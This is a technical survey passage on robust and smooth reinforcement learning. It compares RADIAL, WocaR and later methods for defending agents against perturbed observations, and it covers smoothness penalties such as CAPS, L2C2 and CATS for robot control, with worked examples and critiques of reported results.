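SA-PPO and SA-DQN can penalize a harmless change of action as heavily as a disastrous one, although an attacker gains only from changes that lower the return. The bound δg/(1−γ) grows with g, the largest difference in Q-value between the actions available in any state, which is a reason to concentrate the penalty where a wrong action greatly lowers the return.

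*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extends the objection with the example of an agent that has to walk home. Two policies earn the same clean return, but one leads past a bomb, where even a tiny change of action is fatal. Smoothing penalizes changes of action and so makes them smaller, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the other route, which avoids the danger altogether.

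RADIAL (Robust Adversarial Loss) penalizes changes of action more heavily when they lose more return. WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) also estimates the return under attack and trains the agent to choose safer routes.

### RADIAL for discrete actions

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train the agent on a mixture of two losses,

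κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv,

where L_nom is the ordinary loss and L_adv accounts for perturbations. Here κ = 1 means ordinary training, whereas in SA-DQN κ = 0 does. The experiments use κ = 0.8 for DQN and 0.5 for PPO.

For DQN, let a be the action in a stored step and y any other action. The Q-value that the agent loses by taking y instead of a is D(y) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)}. The loss is then

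L_adv = Σ_y D(y) · max{ 0, (highest Q of y in the ball) − (lowest Q of a in the ball) + ½D(y) },

averaged over the stored steps. IBP supplies the highest and lowest values. The second factor measures how far the ranges of the two actions overlap, plus a margin of half their difference in value.

Take the Pong frame from the discussion of SA-DQN, but suppose that the range for "down" now reaches as high as the range for "stay":

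| Action | Q-value at s | Range over the ball | D | Overlap + margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | | | |
| Stay | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Down | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 + 0.35 | 0.28 |

The ranges for "down" and "stay" both overlap the range for "up" by 0.05, so SA-DQN's hinge would penalize them equally if it used these ranges. RADIAL's penalty is nine times as large for "down" as for "stay". The gradient that separates the ranges is proportional to D, so it is 3.5 times as strong for "down". Training treats D as a constant because otherwise it could lower the penalty by giving good and bad actions the same Q-value.

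The margin solves a problem with SA-DQN, which requires a fixed lead even when two actions are almost equally good. If the network's output is constant over the ball, the ranges shrink to points and the overlap plus the margin is −½D, so the penalty is 0 however close the two Q-values are. In Oikarinen and colleagues' plot of Q-value errors over one episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimates the discounted rewards that follow, and RADIAL has a smaller bias. This fits the argument, though one episode is little evidence.

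The factor of ½ was chosen for simplicity and not tuned, but it matters. On RoadRunner, a factor of 0.25 cut the clean return from 44,495 to 20,385, and a factor of 0.75 cut it to 4,870. The agent trained with 0.75 also scored exactly 4,870 under every attack, so it had probably stopped responding to its observations. Training with no margin at all didn't produce the desired robustness.

Another weakness is that a is whatever action the agent took, even a random exploratory one. If a is the worst action, D is 0 for all the others and the penalty disappears. A symmetric version of the loss fixes this. On BankHeist it raised the return under the strongest attack from 1,183 to 1,305, but on RoadRunner it lowered the clean return to 34,905.

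RADIAL also bounds each action's value separately, so it can penalize an overlap between bounds that no single observation would produce. It still seems to work well with such loose bounds. In most comparisons, RADIAL with IBP alone did as well as or better than RADIAL with the tighter CROWN-IBP, while SA-DQN with IBP scored 0 on BankHeist. This may be because a spurious overlap between two actions with nearly equal values adds almost nothing to a weighted penalty.

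### RADIAL for PPO

A PPO agent's network has no separate output for each torque, so there are no ranges to compare. RADIAL-PPO instead minimizes an upper bound on the PPO loss over the ball. To compute this bound, it replaces the new policy's probability of the recorded action in the ratio ρ. It uses the lowest probability in the ball if the action's advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative, because these replacements can only raise the loss.

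For a Gaussian policy, the recorded action is least probable when the mean is farthest from it and most probable when the mean is nearest. Suppose a one-joint policy has σ = 1 and a mean of 0 at s, perturbations within the ball can move the mean between −0.2 and 0.2, and the agent took the action 1. If the policy at s hasn't changed since then, ρ is 1 without an attack and lies between 0.80 and 1.20 with one. An advantage of +2 gives a clean loss of −2 and a worst-case loss of −1.6, while an advantage of −2 gives losses of 2 and 2.4. With an advantage of ±0.1, meaning the action is only slightly better or worse than average, the same shift in the mean raises the loss by only 0.02.

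This bound is pessimistic because it allows a different mean for each action the agent might draw. A real attacker has to choose the false observation before the agent draws its action, and each observation gives only one mean. The weight also has a gap, because it is the advantage of an action the agent took when not under attack. An action that only an attacker would cause may therefore never enter the loss.

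### RADIAL's results and training time

On Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues fine-tuned the plain DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released, using the same radius of 1/255. The table gives the clean return, then the return under PGD attacks with radii of 1/255 and 5/255:

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,238 → 1,237 → 1,130 | 1,350 → 1,350 → 1,183 |
| Freeway | 30.0 → 30.0 → 27.7 | 33.2 → 33.4 → 29.1 |
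| Pong | 21 → 21 → −19.8 | 21 → 21 → 21 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 → 44,300 → 3,350 | 44,495 → 44,445 → 23,820 |

Neither agent loses much reward at the radius it trained with. RADIAL's advantage appears mainly at five times that radius, on Pong and RoadRunner. However, this attack tries to change the agent's action regardless of how much reward the change loses. That favors RADIAL, which deliberately allows changes that lose little reward. Against a learned attacker at 3/255 in Liang and colleagues' tests, RADIAL-DQN scored only 1,290 points on RoadRunner, while SA-DQN scored 5,516.

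The overlap loss also did better than RADIAL's other loss for DQN, a strict upper bound on the perturbed DQN loss. Agents trained on that bound had their RoadRunner score fall from 40,815 to 4,240 under an attack of size 1/255, and they averaged only 9.9 on Pong without an attack.

For continuous control, the attack maximized the change in the agent's action. At the training radius of 0.075, RADIAL-PPO scored higher than SA-PPO on Walker2d (4,475 to 3,264) and Hopper (3,252 to 3,165). On HalfCheetah, at a radius of 0.15, SA-PPO scored slightly higher (4,173 to 4,009).

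ProcGen is a set of video games with automatically generated levels, so researchers can test agents on unseen levels. On new levels of the game Fruitbot, a 5/255 attack reduced plain PPO's return from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL-PPO's return fell only from 26.1 to 25.8. Robust training reduced the clean return more on Jumper, from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels.

Oikarinen and colleagues claim that RADIAL agents take 2 to 10 times less computation to train than Zhang and colleagues' agents. For DQN they give a factor of about six, excluding the ordinary training that comes first. Including it, RADIAL takes 17 hours and SA-DQN takes 35. On MuJoCo, RADIAL-PPO took about two-thirds as long as SA-PPO, which they attribute to using IBP instead of CROWN-IBP. Newer measurements by Andam and colleagues on HalfCheetah seem to support that explanation, because RADIAL took 2.4 hours and the SA-PPO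 penalty took 2.2 when both methods spent about equally long on relaxations.

### WocaR's three parts

RADIAL computes its weights from Q-values and advantages that estimate returns without later attacks. Near the bomb, a step toward danger may appear to reduce the return only slightly, because an unattacked agent would step back. WocaR trains a second critic, W(s, a), to estimate the return after action a if the worst attacker interferes at every later step.

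The first part of the method is the training of this critic. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target for W(s, a) is

r + γ · min{ W(s′, â) : â is an action that an attacker can cause at s′ }.

Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and the agent's preferred action at s′ is worth 10, but an attacker can also make it take actions worth 9 or −50. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 · 10 = 10.9, while the target for W is 1 − 0.99 · 50 = −48.5. If the policy were smooth enough at s′ to rule out the action worth −50, the target for W would rise to 1 + 0.99 · 9 ≈ 9.9.

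This works without an attacker because a false observation can do harm only by changing the action. A recorded step shows what follows from action a in state s, regardless of why the agent took it. To cover every observation an attacker might present, the program needs only the set of actions those observations can cause, which a convex relaxation of the policy network provides. Liang and colleagues prove that with the exact set, repeating the update from any initial guess converges to the true worst-case value, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ each time.

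A relaxation gives a set that is too large, so the estimate is too low. For continuous actions, the set is a box of torques, and WocaR uses 50 steps of gradient descent to search it for the lowest W. The search takes 18% of the training time. If it misses the minimum, the estimate is too high, so the trained critic isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

The second part uses W to improve the policy. WocaR-PPO adds a weighted W(s, a) to the advantage in the clipped PPO objective, and the weight grows during training to 0.5 on Ant and 0.8 on the other tasks. The agent then avoids the route past the bomb, even though that route's clean return is as good. WocaR-DQN mixes ordinary and worst-case values in the target for a separate Q-network, which chooses the actions. The printed formula multiplies the ordinary value by κ and the worst-case value by 1 − κ. According to the appendix, κ starts at 0 and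 rises to 0.5, but with this formula, training would start with the worst case alone. The formula matches the description only if κ and 1 − κ are swapped.

The third part is a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's, multiplied in each state by

w(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

In Pong, a frame with the ball close to the agent's paddle gets a high weight, and a frame where the choice of action makes little difference gets a low one. The weight applies to the whole state, so in the frame in the table above, where w is 0.7, a switch to "stay" gets the same weight as a switch to "down". RADIAL would distinguish between the two. The minimum also runs over all actions, including those that no attacker can cause.

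WocaR-PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so it uses V(s) − min_a W(s, a) as the weight instead, which is a different quantity. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, but later attacks will reduce the return by 20 points. The original weight is 0 because the choice of action doesn't matter, while the PPO weight is 20.

### WocaR's returns and costs

Liang and colleagues tested each agent under random noise and four stronger attacks, including two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under any of them:

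| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 → 2,512 | 4,724 → 2,674 | 6,032 → 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,705 → 856 | 3,740 → 1,439 | 3,616 → 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 → 1,042 | 5,251 → 1,395 | 4,156 → 2,722 |
| Ant | 4,292 → −1,296 | 5,076 → 1,544 | 5,596 → 3,164 |

WocaR has the best worst-case return on every task, though it gives up some clean return on Walker2d. Part of its lead may come from a difference in networks, since the appendix describes WocaR-PPO's network as recurrent, meaning it has a memory, and the plain PPO agents' networks as fully connected.

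On Atari, WocaR-DQN also scored highest against the learned attacker at 3/255 in all four games. On RoadRunner it scored 8,239, more than six times RADIAL's 1,290 but still 81% below its own clean return of 44,156.

WocaR takes about half as long to train as methods that train an attacker alongside the agent. It usually saves less time over other penalty methods. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO took 2.3 hours, SA-PPO 3.0 and RADIAL-PPO 3.2. On Ant, WocaR-PPO took 8.7 hours and SA-PPO 8.9, although the accompanying text gives WocaR's time as 4 hours. WocaR-DQN took 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN.

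### Which part does the work

In Liang and colleagues' ablation, removing the weight w(s) made WocaR-PPO less robust on all four MuJoCo tasks, and adding it to SA-PPO made that agent more robust. Removing the whole smoothness penalty also hurt, but the agent still did better than agents trained against a learned attacker. They conclude that the worst-case critic and the policy update that uses it contribute most.

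Newer tests contradict this. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained RADIAL and WocaR with and without the SA-PPO penalty and attacked every agent with 2,328 learned attackers. These are the lowest returns:

| Task | SA alone | RADIAL alone | RADIAL + SA | WocaR alone | WocaR + SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
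| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,028 | 4,614 | −89 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 859 | 1,054 | 596 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 543 | 3,977 | 185 | 4,444 |

Without a smoothness penalty, WocaR's agents had the highest clean returns of the five on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but lost almost all of that return under attack. The equations suggest this is because the policy update changes how likely the agent is to choose each action at the true state but treats the set of actions an attacker can cause as fixed. The smoothness penalty is the only part of WocaR that directly makes that set smaller.

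The combination is clearly better than the SA-PPO penalty alone on HalfCheetah and about equal to it on Hopper. The very large gain on Walker2d may be partly due to a weak baseline. Under the robust Sarsa attack, the SA agent scored 803 on Walker2d, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported more than 2,000 for theirs in 2020 and Liang and colleagues reported 3,808. The newer test used many more versions of that attack, but it also included only agents that had passed a screen for clean return, and its SA agent had a very high clean return of 6,129.

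The results do not show whether the weight w(s) helps. Andam and colleagues report that existing code for WocaR omits it, so it is unclear which code produced the ablation. A large-scale comparison of weighted and unweighted penalties, with everything else equal, would settle the question.

### When the weights are wrong

There is a theoretical argument for combining a cost-weighted loss with a uniform penalty. It starts from the identity that gives the lost return in terms of the average advantage of the attacked agent's actions. That average covers the states that the *attacked* agent visits, but training has data only from the unattacked one. To account for the difference, Andam and colleagues add a term for the total variation distance:

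lost return ≤ −(average advantage under attack)/(1−γ) + [2γA_max/(1−γ)²] · (average total variation distance).

Both averages are now over states that the unattacked agent visits, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage anywhere. The first term corresponds to RADIAL's loss and the second to the SA-PPO penalty. RADIAL's impossible attacker, who picks a different mean for each action, only makes the first term larger, so the inequality still holds. A similar bound applies to WocaR. The paper also gives the corrected constant for Theorem 5.

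Andam and colleagues say that this explains why the combination is more robust. It makes the combination plausible, but a term can appear in an upper bound without being needed. With γ = 0.99, A_max = 1 and a distance of 1% in every state, the second term is 198. The bound δg/(1−γ) limits the total loss to 2, because g can't exceed twice A_max. This bound needs no second term because it uses the largest loss from a wrong action over all states, including those that only an attacked agent reaches. In practice that loss is unknown and has to be estimated, and a uniform penalty hedges against errors in the estimates.

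Such errors are likely in the states that matter for robustness. An attack may leave a robot half fallen, a posture that rarely occurs in undisturbed training. If the critic wrongly rates all actions there as equally good, RADIAL and WocaR give that state little or no weight. A uniform penalty gives it the same weight as any other state in the batch, but can't help with postures that never appear in the batch.

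WocaR's critic also tends to be too pessimistic, because its target takes the minimum of several noisy estimates. If three actions are all worth 10 and the critic estimates them at 9, 10 and 11, the minimum is 9. These errors add up over time, so at γ = 0.99, a minimum that is 0.1 too low at every step lowers the final estimate by 9.9. Liang and colleagues show that the critic's estimates rise and fall with the real return under attack during training, though on a different scale because of reward normalization. This supports using the critic as a rough measure of progress, but it doesn't show that the critic ranks states or actions correctly, which the weights depend on.

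### Later methods

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) softens the minimum. One version of its target mixes the worst value in the ball with the average over the ball. With a weight of 0.1 on the worst case, a worst value of −50 and an average of 8 give 2.2. This mixing reduces the influence of a single bad estimate, but also that of a truly disastrous outcome. The proof that the estimates converge follows WocaR's.

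For small drones with unreliable GPS, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) replaces the search for the worst observation with a formula based on the gradient of the value function. The formula is fast to compute, but its error bound holds only if that gradient changes slowly within the perturbation set.

Advis, the method in Andam and colleagues' *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, needs no second critic. It reweights the returns of recorded episodes by how likely each action would have been under RADIAL's worst-case probabilities. An episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step, so a ratio of 0.8 at each of 100 steps reduces the weight to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Advis therefore uses short windows of each episode. With similar batch sizes, it trained in 1.7 hours, faster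 than SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR. Its worst return on Hopper was 1,569, higher than any in the table above. On Walker2d it reached only 2,155, about half the return of WocaR with the SA-PPO penalty.

RaC-Radial, from *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keeps both terms of the bound on lost return and adjusts their weight automatically. The weight rises when the estimated bound exceeds a tolerance, such as 20% of the clean return, and falls otherwise. Of the eight methods in that study, RaC-Radial had the highest worst-case return on Hopper (1,487) and Walker2d (4,644). On HalfCheetah it reached 3,728, while the best method, RaC-SA, reached 4,802. RaC-SA adjusts its penalty in the same way, but the penalty is uniform rather than weighted by value. The tolerance is only a training target, and on Hopper the RaC-Radial agent trained with a tolerance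 of 20% lost 43% of its clean return to the strongest attacker.

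## SR²L, CAPS and later penalties for smooth robot control

Penalties on changes of action are useful even when nobody tampers with a robot's sensors. Robotics researchers use almost the same penalty as SA-PPO's to make agents learn faster, stop motors from jittering, save power and transfer controllers from simulation to hardware. Most of their methods compare the action at s with the action at a random neighbor or at the robot's next state, instead of searching for the worst observation in a ball around s. This takes much less computation but gives much less protection against an attacker.

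### SR²L: smoothing for faster learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li et al., 2020) introduced SR²L (smooth regularized reinforcement learning) to reduce how much experience an agent needs. Its penalty acts as a smoothness prior, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to nearby states.

One version extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. Its penalty is the average over visited states of

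max { ½ KL(π(·|s)‖π(·|ŝ)) + ½ KL(π(·|ŝ)‖π(·|s)) : ŝ ∈ B(s) }.

For Gaussian policies whose variance doesn't depend on the state, the two KL divergences are equal, so this penalty is the same as SA-PPO's. The version for DDPG's actor penalizes the largest value of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖² over ŝ in the ball, like the squared form of SA-DDPG's penalty.

Shen and colleagues also tried smoothing DDPG's critic instead of its actor, by penalizing

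max { (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))² : ŝ ∈ B(s) }

for each stored action a. A smooth critic doesn't guarantee a smooth policy, though. Suppose that Q(s, a) = s·a, where s is a single number and actions lie between −1 and 1. A shift of 0.01 in s changes Q by at most 0.01, but the best action jumps from −1 to 1 as s crosses zero.

Shen and colleagues used each method to train ten agents per task for 500,000 steps on simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer. With TRPO, the penalty raised the mean return on all four tasks and reduced the variation between runs early in training. It mainly improved the worst runs on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and the best runs on Ant. Both regularized versions of DDPG also beat plain DDPG. The comparison somewhat favors SR²L, because its radius and weight were tuned while the plain algorithms kept their default settings.

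They then perturbed the observations on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, either at random within the ball or by taking ten steps of gradient ascent on the change in the action. Under both kinds of perturbation, the return of the SR²L agents fell much more slowly than that of the plain agents as ε grew.

The gradient attack may have been weak. Each step in the printed algorithm moves the observation by 0.2ε times the gradient, rather than 0.2ε times its sign. For the policy μ(x) = 2x with ε = 0.01, ten such steps increase the initial displacement by only 17%. If the code uses this update, the search stays close to its random starting point in both training and the test.

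### CAPS: smoothing against jitter

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) started from a problem with drones controlled by networks trained in simulation. The networks raised and lowered the motor speeds so rapidly that the motors overheated and drained the battery, and the drone was sometimes impossible to fly.

The problem appears even in a trivial task where an agent observes its distance from a goal and its action is added to its position. The best action equals the observation, but standard algorithms learned to take nearly all-or-nothing steps, so the agent overshot the goal and had to come back.

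The remedy, called CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), adds two terms to the loss:

λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ + λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖,

where s̄ comes from a Gaussian distribution around s_t. The first term is for temporal smoothness and keeps consecutive actions similar. The second is for spatial smoothness and keeps actions similar when the sensors are slightly wrong. Neither term needs an inner maximization, so CAPS adds little more than an extra pass through the policy network for each neighbor.

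To measure jitter, Mysore and colleagues split the sequence of actions into its frequencies and computed a smoothness score,

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σᵢ Mᵢ fᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of actions per second. Despite its name, a higher score means rougher control. A motor that shakes 40 times a second adds ten times as much to the score as one that sways 4 times a second with the same amplitude. Halving every action halves the score, and an agent that never changes its action scores 0, so the score means little without the return.

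CAPS lowered the score in all 16 combinations of four algorithms and four simulated tasks. Return rose on Ant with every algorithm but fell in nine of the other twelve combinations. On Pendulum, for example, DDPG's score fell by 85% and its return fell from −146 to −188.

The drone test compared CAPS with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to get smooth control through an elaborate reward, and with PID, a standard controller that involves no learning. These are the results from real flights:

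| Controller | Smoothness score × 1,000 | Current (amps) | Tracking error (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 4.3 | 22.87 | 5.19 |
| PID | 0.4 | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| PPO, both terms (CAPS) | 0.16 | 4.86 | 9.28 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 0.37 | 4.59 | 14.85 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 1.10 | 7.59 | 7.82 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. The pilot found this error acceptable. All ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, whereas the Neuroflight agent was the best its developers had trained. CAPS also needed only a tenth as much training data. These gains aren't due to the penalty alone, because the CAPS agents also trained with a simpler reward.

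The rows for the separate terms are a fairer test of the penalty. With only the temporal term, the score was 0.056 in simulation and about 20 times as high in flight. With both terms, it was 0.021 in simulation and about eight times as high in flight. This supports the idea that the temporal term is enough in a well-modeled environment, while the spatial term matters more when the real drone behaves differently from the simulated one.

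### Random neighbors and worst-case neighbors

CAPS's spatial term looks like SA-DDPG's penalty, except that it uses a random neighboring state instead of the worst one, which makes a big difference in high dimensions.

If a policy has one action and 100 inputs, and the action changes by g per unit change in any input, an attacker who can shift every input by ε can push them all in the harmful direction and move the action by 100εg. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε pushes some inputs up and others down, so most of the effects cancel and the action changes with a standard deviation of only √100 · εg = 10εg. To match the attacker, the noise would have to produce a change of ten standard deviations, which practically never happens.

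To first order, worst-case training penalizes the sum of the absolute gradients, while Gaussian training penalizes the square root of the sum of their squares. With d inputs, the first quantity is at most √d times the second, which is a factor of about 3.3 for Hopper's 11 coordinates and 19 for Humanoid's 376. If the action depends on only one input, the two quantities are equal and the attacker has no advantage over Gaussian noise.

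Shrinking one of these quantities also limits the other, so random smoothing gives some protection against an attacker. Making the noise √d times as large would close the gap for a linear policy, but on a real network the sampled neighbors would mostly lie far outside the attacker's box. The penalty would then flatten the policy over a wide region and might still miss a steep jump close to s.

### Rewards and filters as alternatives

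The most common way to discourage jitter is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. Mysore and colleagues consider this less reliable than putting the penalty in the policy's loss, because the agent has to learn about smoothness indirectly. The reward affects the policy only through noisy estimates of how good each action was. With a penalty in the loss, the program can compute exactly how each weight affects the difference between two actions. A reward that includes the penalty also depends on the previous action, so the agent needs that action as an extra input to predict its reward.

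The right size for such a reward depends on all the other rewards in the task, as Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) point out in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which these reward terms increased oscillation when other rewards were sparse.

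The direct evidence is weaker than the argument, because Neuroflight is a single hand-designed reward and nobody tuned it and CAPS with equal effort. Kobayashi and Yamanaka kept the usual smoothness rewards when they trained a walking robot, and found that adding a loss penalty made its motion smoother. This supports adding a penalty, but it doesn't show that the rewards were useless.

Filtering a trained agent's output can make control worse, even though it seems simpler. On the goal-tracking task, Mysore and colleagues found that some filters made the agent overshoot and oscillate, and one made it lose control completely. A filter delays or weakens each action, so the environment no longer responds as it did in training, and the agent may overcompensate.

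### Over-smoothing and L2C2

CAPS can smooth too much. Taken to the extreme, its temporal term makes every action in an episode the same, and its spatial term requires someone to choose the width of the Gaussian for each task. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, proposed a locally Lipschitz continuous constraint that takes the width from the robot's own motion. For a step from s to s′, each coordinate of the neighbor is

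s̄ᵢ = sᵢ + uᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ), with uᵢ drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

If a knee angle is 0.50 radians at s and 0.53 at s′, the neighbor's knee angle lies between 0.47 and 0.53. The penalty is weaker for neighbors farther from s, so the agent has more freedom to act differently at s′.

Kobayashi tested L2C2 with 18 random seeds on four simulated tasks with Gaussian noise in the observations. Unlike SA-PPO, which trains on true states, these agents also trained on the noisy observations. On Hopper, L2C2 raised the return from 1,562 to 2,092. On Ant, it changed the action 16% less between steps at about the same return. CAPS reached a return of only 911 on Ant, compared with 2,724 without a penalty, and its actions hardly changed from step to step.

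This poor result reflects CAPS's default settings more than the method, because Kobayashi took the weights from the published code and didn't tune them for each task. Mysore and colleagues had reported a 14% higher return on Ant with PPO, and Ahn and colleagues later measured a gain of 33%.

L2C2 also lets the policy be arbitrarily sensitive, without penalty, to a sensor reading that stays constant from one step to the next, because s̄ and s then have the same value in that coordinate. CAPS does penalize this sensitivity, because its Gaussian noise perturbs every coordinate.

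### Changing the weight or the measure of roughness

A racing car has to brake and steer sharply at bends, so over-smoothing its actions is dangerous. In *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023) kept both CAPS terms but multiplied them by √(speed × reward), with speed and reward each scaled to between 0 and 1. The penalty weakens when the car is slow or its reward is low, so the agent can change its actions more freely.

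The car steers by camera, so the researchers created neighboring images by changing the brightness, adding blur, or rotating and shifting the picture. Without a smoothness penalty, agents finished 59% of simulated runs, compared with 87% with a constant penalty and 95% with the adaptive weight. On a real track, they finished 7, 9 and 11 of 15 attempts, respectively. The order is the same as in simulation, but a difference of four runs in 15 could easily be due to chance.

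Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, changed the definition of roughness. CAPS gives the same temporal penalty to the actions 0, 1, 2 as to 0, 1, 0, since the action changes by 1 at each step in both. The first sequence is a steady turn and the second a zigzag. Their method, Grad-CAPS, penalizes the change in the change:

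‖(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})‖.

This is 0 for the steady turn and 2 for the zigzag. Training could still lower it by making all actions smaller, so Lee and colleagues divide it by the net displacement a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}. A zigzag of +15 and −10 then gives the same value as one of +3 and −2.

The final formula loses most of this normalization. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, it multiplies the penalty by tanh(1/|displacement|) instead. A single action between −1 and 1 can't have a displacement above 2, so this factor lies between 0.46 and 1. Small zigzags therefore still receive a much smaller penalty than large ones.

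Grad-CAPS preserved return better than CAPS. With SAC on HalfCheetah, the return was 13,060 without a penalty, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. But Grad-CAPS reduced the average change of action by only 10%, compared with 39% for CAPS. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced it by 34% and achieved a higher return. Lee and colleagues left out the spatial term, so their loss has no term for sensor errors.

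### ASAP: neighbors that the robot could really reach

CAPS and L2C2 both use artificially generated neighboring states, which may be physically impossible. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) introduces ASAP, which counts two states as neighbors if both could have followed the same previous state, so it doesn't have to generate them. ASAP trains a second output of the policy network to predict, from s_{t−1}, the action the agent will take at s_t. Because the next state is uncertain, the best prediction is the average action over all the states that might follow. ASAP then penalizes the squared distance between the actual action and this prediction, and adds a variant of the Grad-CAPS penalty.

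With PPO, ASAP reduced the smoothness score by 43% on average over six tasks. On Walker2d, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.345 while the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. ASAP's new spatial term contributed to the lower score, since the temporal penalty alone reduced it only to 0.541, and adding CAPS's spatial term reduced it only to 0.467. In a more realistic simulation of a robot arm with sensor noise, the average distance between the arm's tip and its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimeters.

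Kwak and Hwang prove that the distance between ASAP's neighbors is bounded. They hold the previous action fixed and vary only the noise in the environment. In MuJoCo, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so the neighborhood in the proof is a single point. The differences between neighbors in those experiments must have come from the random actions the agent took in training, which the proof doesn't cover.

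### L2C2-v2: repairing an implementation

L2C2 showed little benefit in later comparisons. In Ahn and colleagues' PPO tests, its smoothness score on Ant was slightly worse than with no penalty. Several humanoid projects used a simplified version, which picks a point on the line through s and s′ and penalizes the squared difference between the mean actions at s and at that point.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka traced the weakness of the original to its implementation and corrected three faults.

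The weight was nearly always at its minimum because L2C2 divides the penalty by the largest |uᵢ|, and with many coordinates at least one is almost always close to 1. The largest averages 0.92 for Hopper and 0.99 for Ant. The new version, L2C2-v2, raises this maximum to a high power before dividing, so that neighbors get more varied weights. The exponent is meant to make the average weight ten times the minimum in the published settings, but the derivation leaves out a small constant in the denominator. With that constant, the average is only about four times the minimum.

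L2C2's penalty also had little effect when the action distributions were far apart, which is when it was most needed. It used the Hellinger distance between them, which can't exceed 1 and flattens out as it approaches this limit. If two Gaussians have means 10σ apart, moving them another σ apart barely changes the distance, so the penalty gives almost no gradient. L2C2-v2 uses the KL divergence instead, which keeps growing as the distributions move apart.

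Finally, L2C2 averaged the penalty over the batch, so a few very rough states had little influence. L2C2-v2 replaces the average with

T ln Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T),

where xᵢ is the penalty at state i and T is the batch average. If four states have penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets 71% of the gradient's weight instead of 25%. This gives priority to the worst states, but the neighbor at each state is still random. It doesn't replace a search for the worst observation in the neighborhood.

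Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested these changes on three tasks with two algorithms, using 20 seeds and adding Gaussian noise to the observations. L2C2-v2 gave smoother actions in all six task-algorithm combinations and a higher return in five. The new way of combining the batch had a larger effect than changing the weights, which did little on its own. That may be related to the missing constant.

They suggest that L2C2's good results in earlier studies came from its extra penalty on the value function. But in Kobayashi's own 2022 experiments, switching that penalty off made almost no difference, and the actions on Ant were still smoother than without L2C2.

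On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, L2C2-v2 reduced joint speeds, torques and energy use over ten trials without significantly changing how well the robot followed commands. The simplified version did worse than no penalty. In a test with no pauses between commands and twice the sideways speed, the robot without a penalty fell over, while the one with L2C2-v2 stayed on its feet.

### CATS: the temporal term alone

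CATS, the method that Ahn and colleagues proposed in October 2026, drops the spatial term. (The name stands for conditioning for action using only temporal smoothness.) The loss at training step k out of K is

ordinary loss + (k/K) · λ · L_T,

where L_T is the average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² over recorded steps from s to s′, and μ is the mean action. The weight starts at zero and rises steadily, so the agent can first learn to walk and then learn to walk smoothly. SA-PPO raises ε during training for a similar reason.

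The claim is that penalizing differences between consecutive actions also brings the actions at neighboring states closer together. If the robot can reach the same next state s′ from either state u or state v, the penalty pulls the actions at u and v toward the action at s′, and therefore toward each other.

To measure this, let L_S be the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² when u and v are two independent draws from the states that precede the same s′. Then

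L_S ≤ 2L_T.

For any given s′, the average squared distance between two independently drawn actions is twice the average squared distance from the mean action. The average squared distance from the mean is no greater than that from any other point, including the action at s′. Averaging over all s′ proves the result.

If the robot reaches s′ half the time from u with action 0 and half the time from v with action 1, and its action at s′ is 0.5, then L_T is 0.25. Two independent draws differ half the time, so L_S is 0.5 and the two sides are equal.

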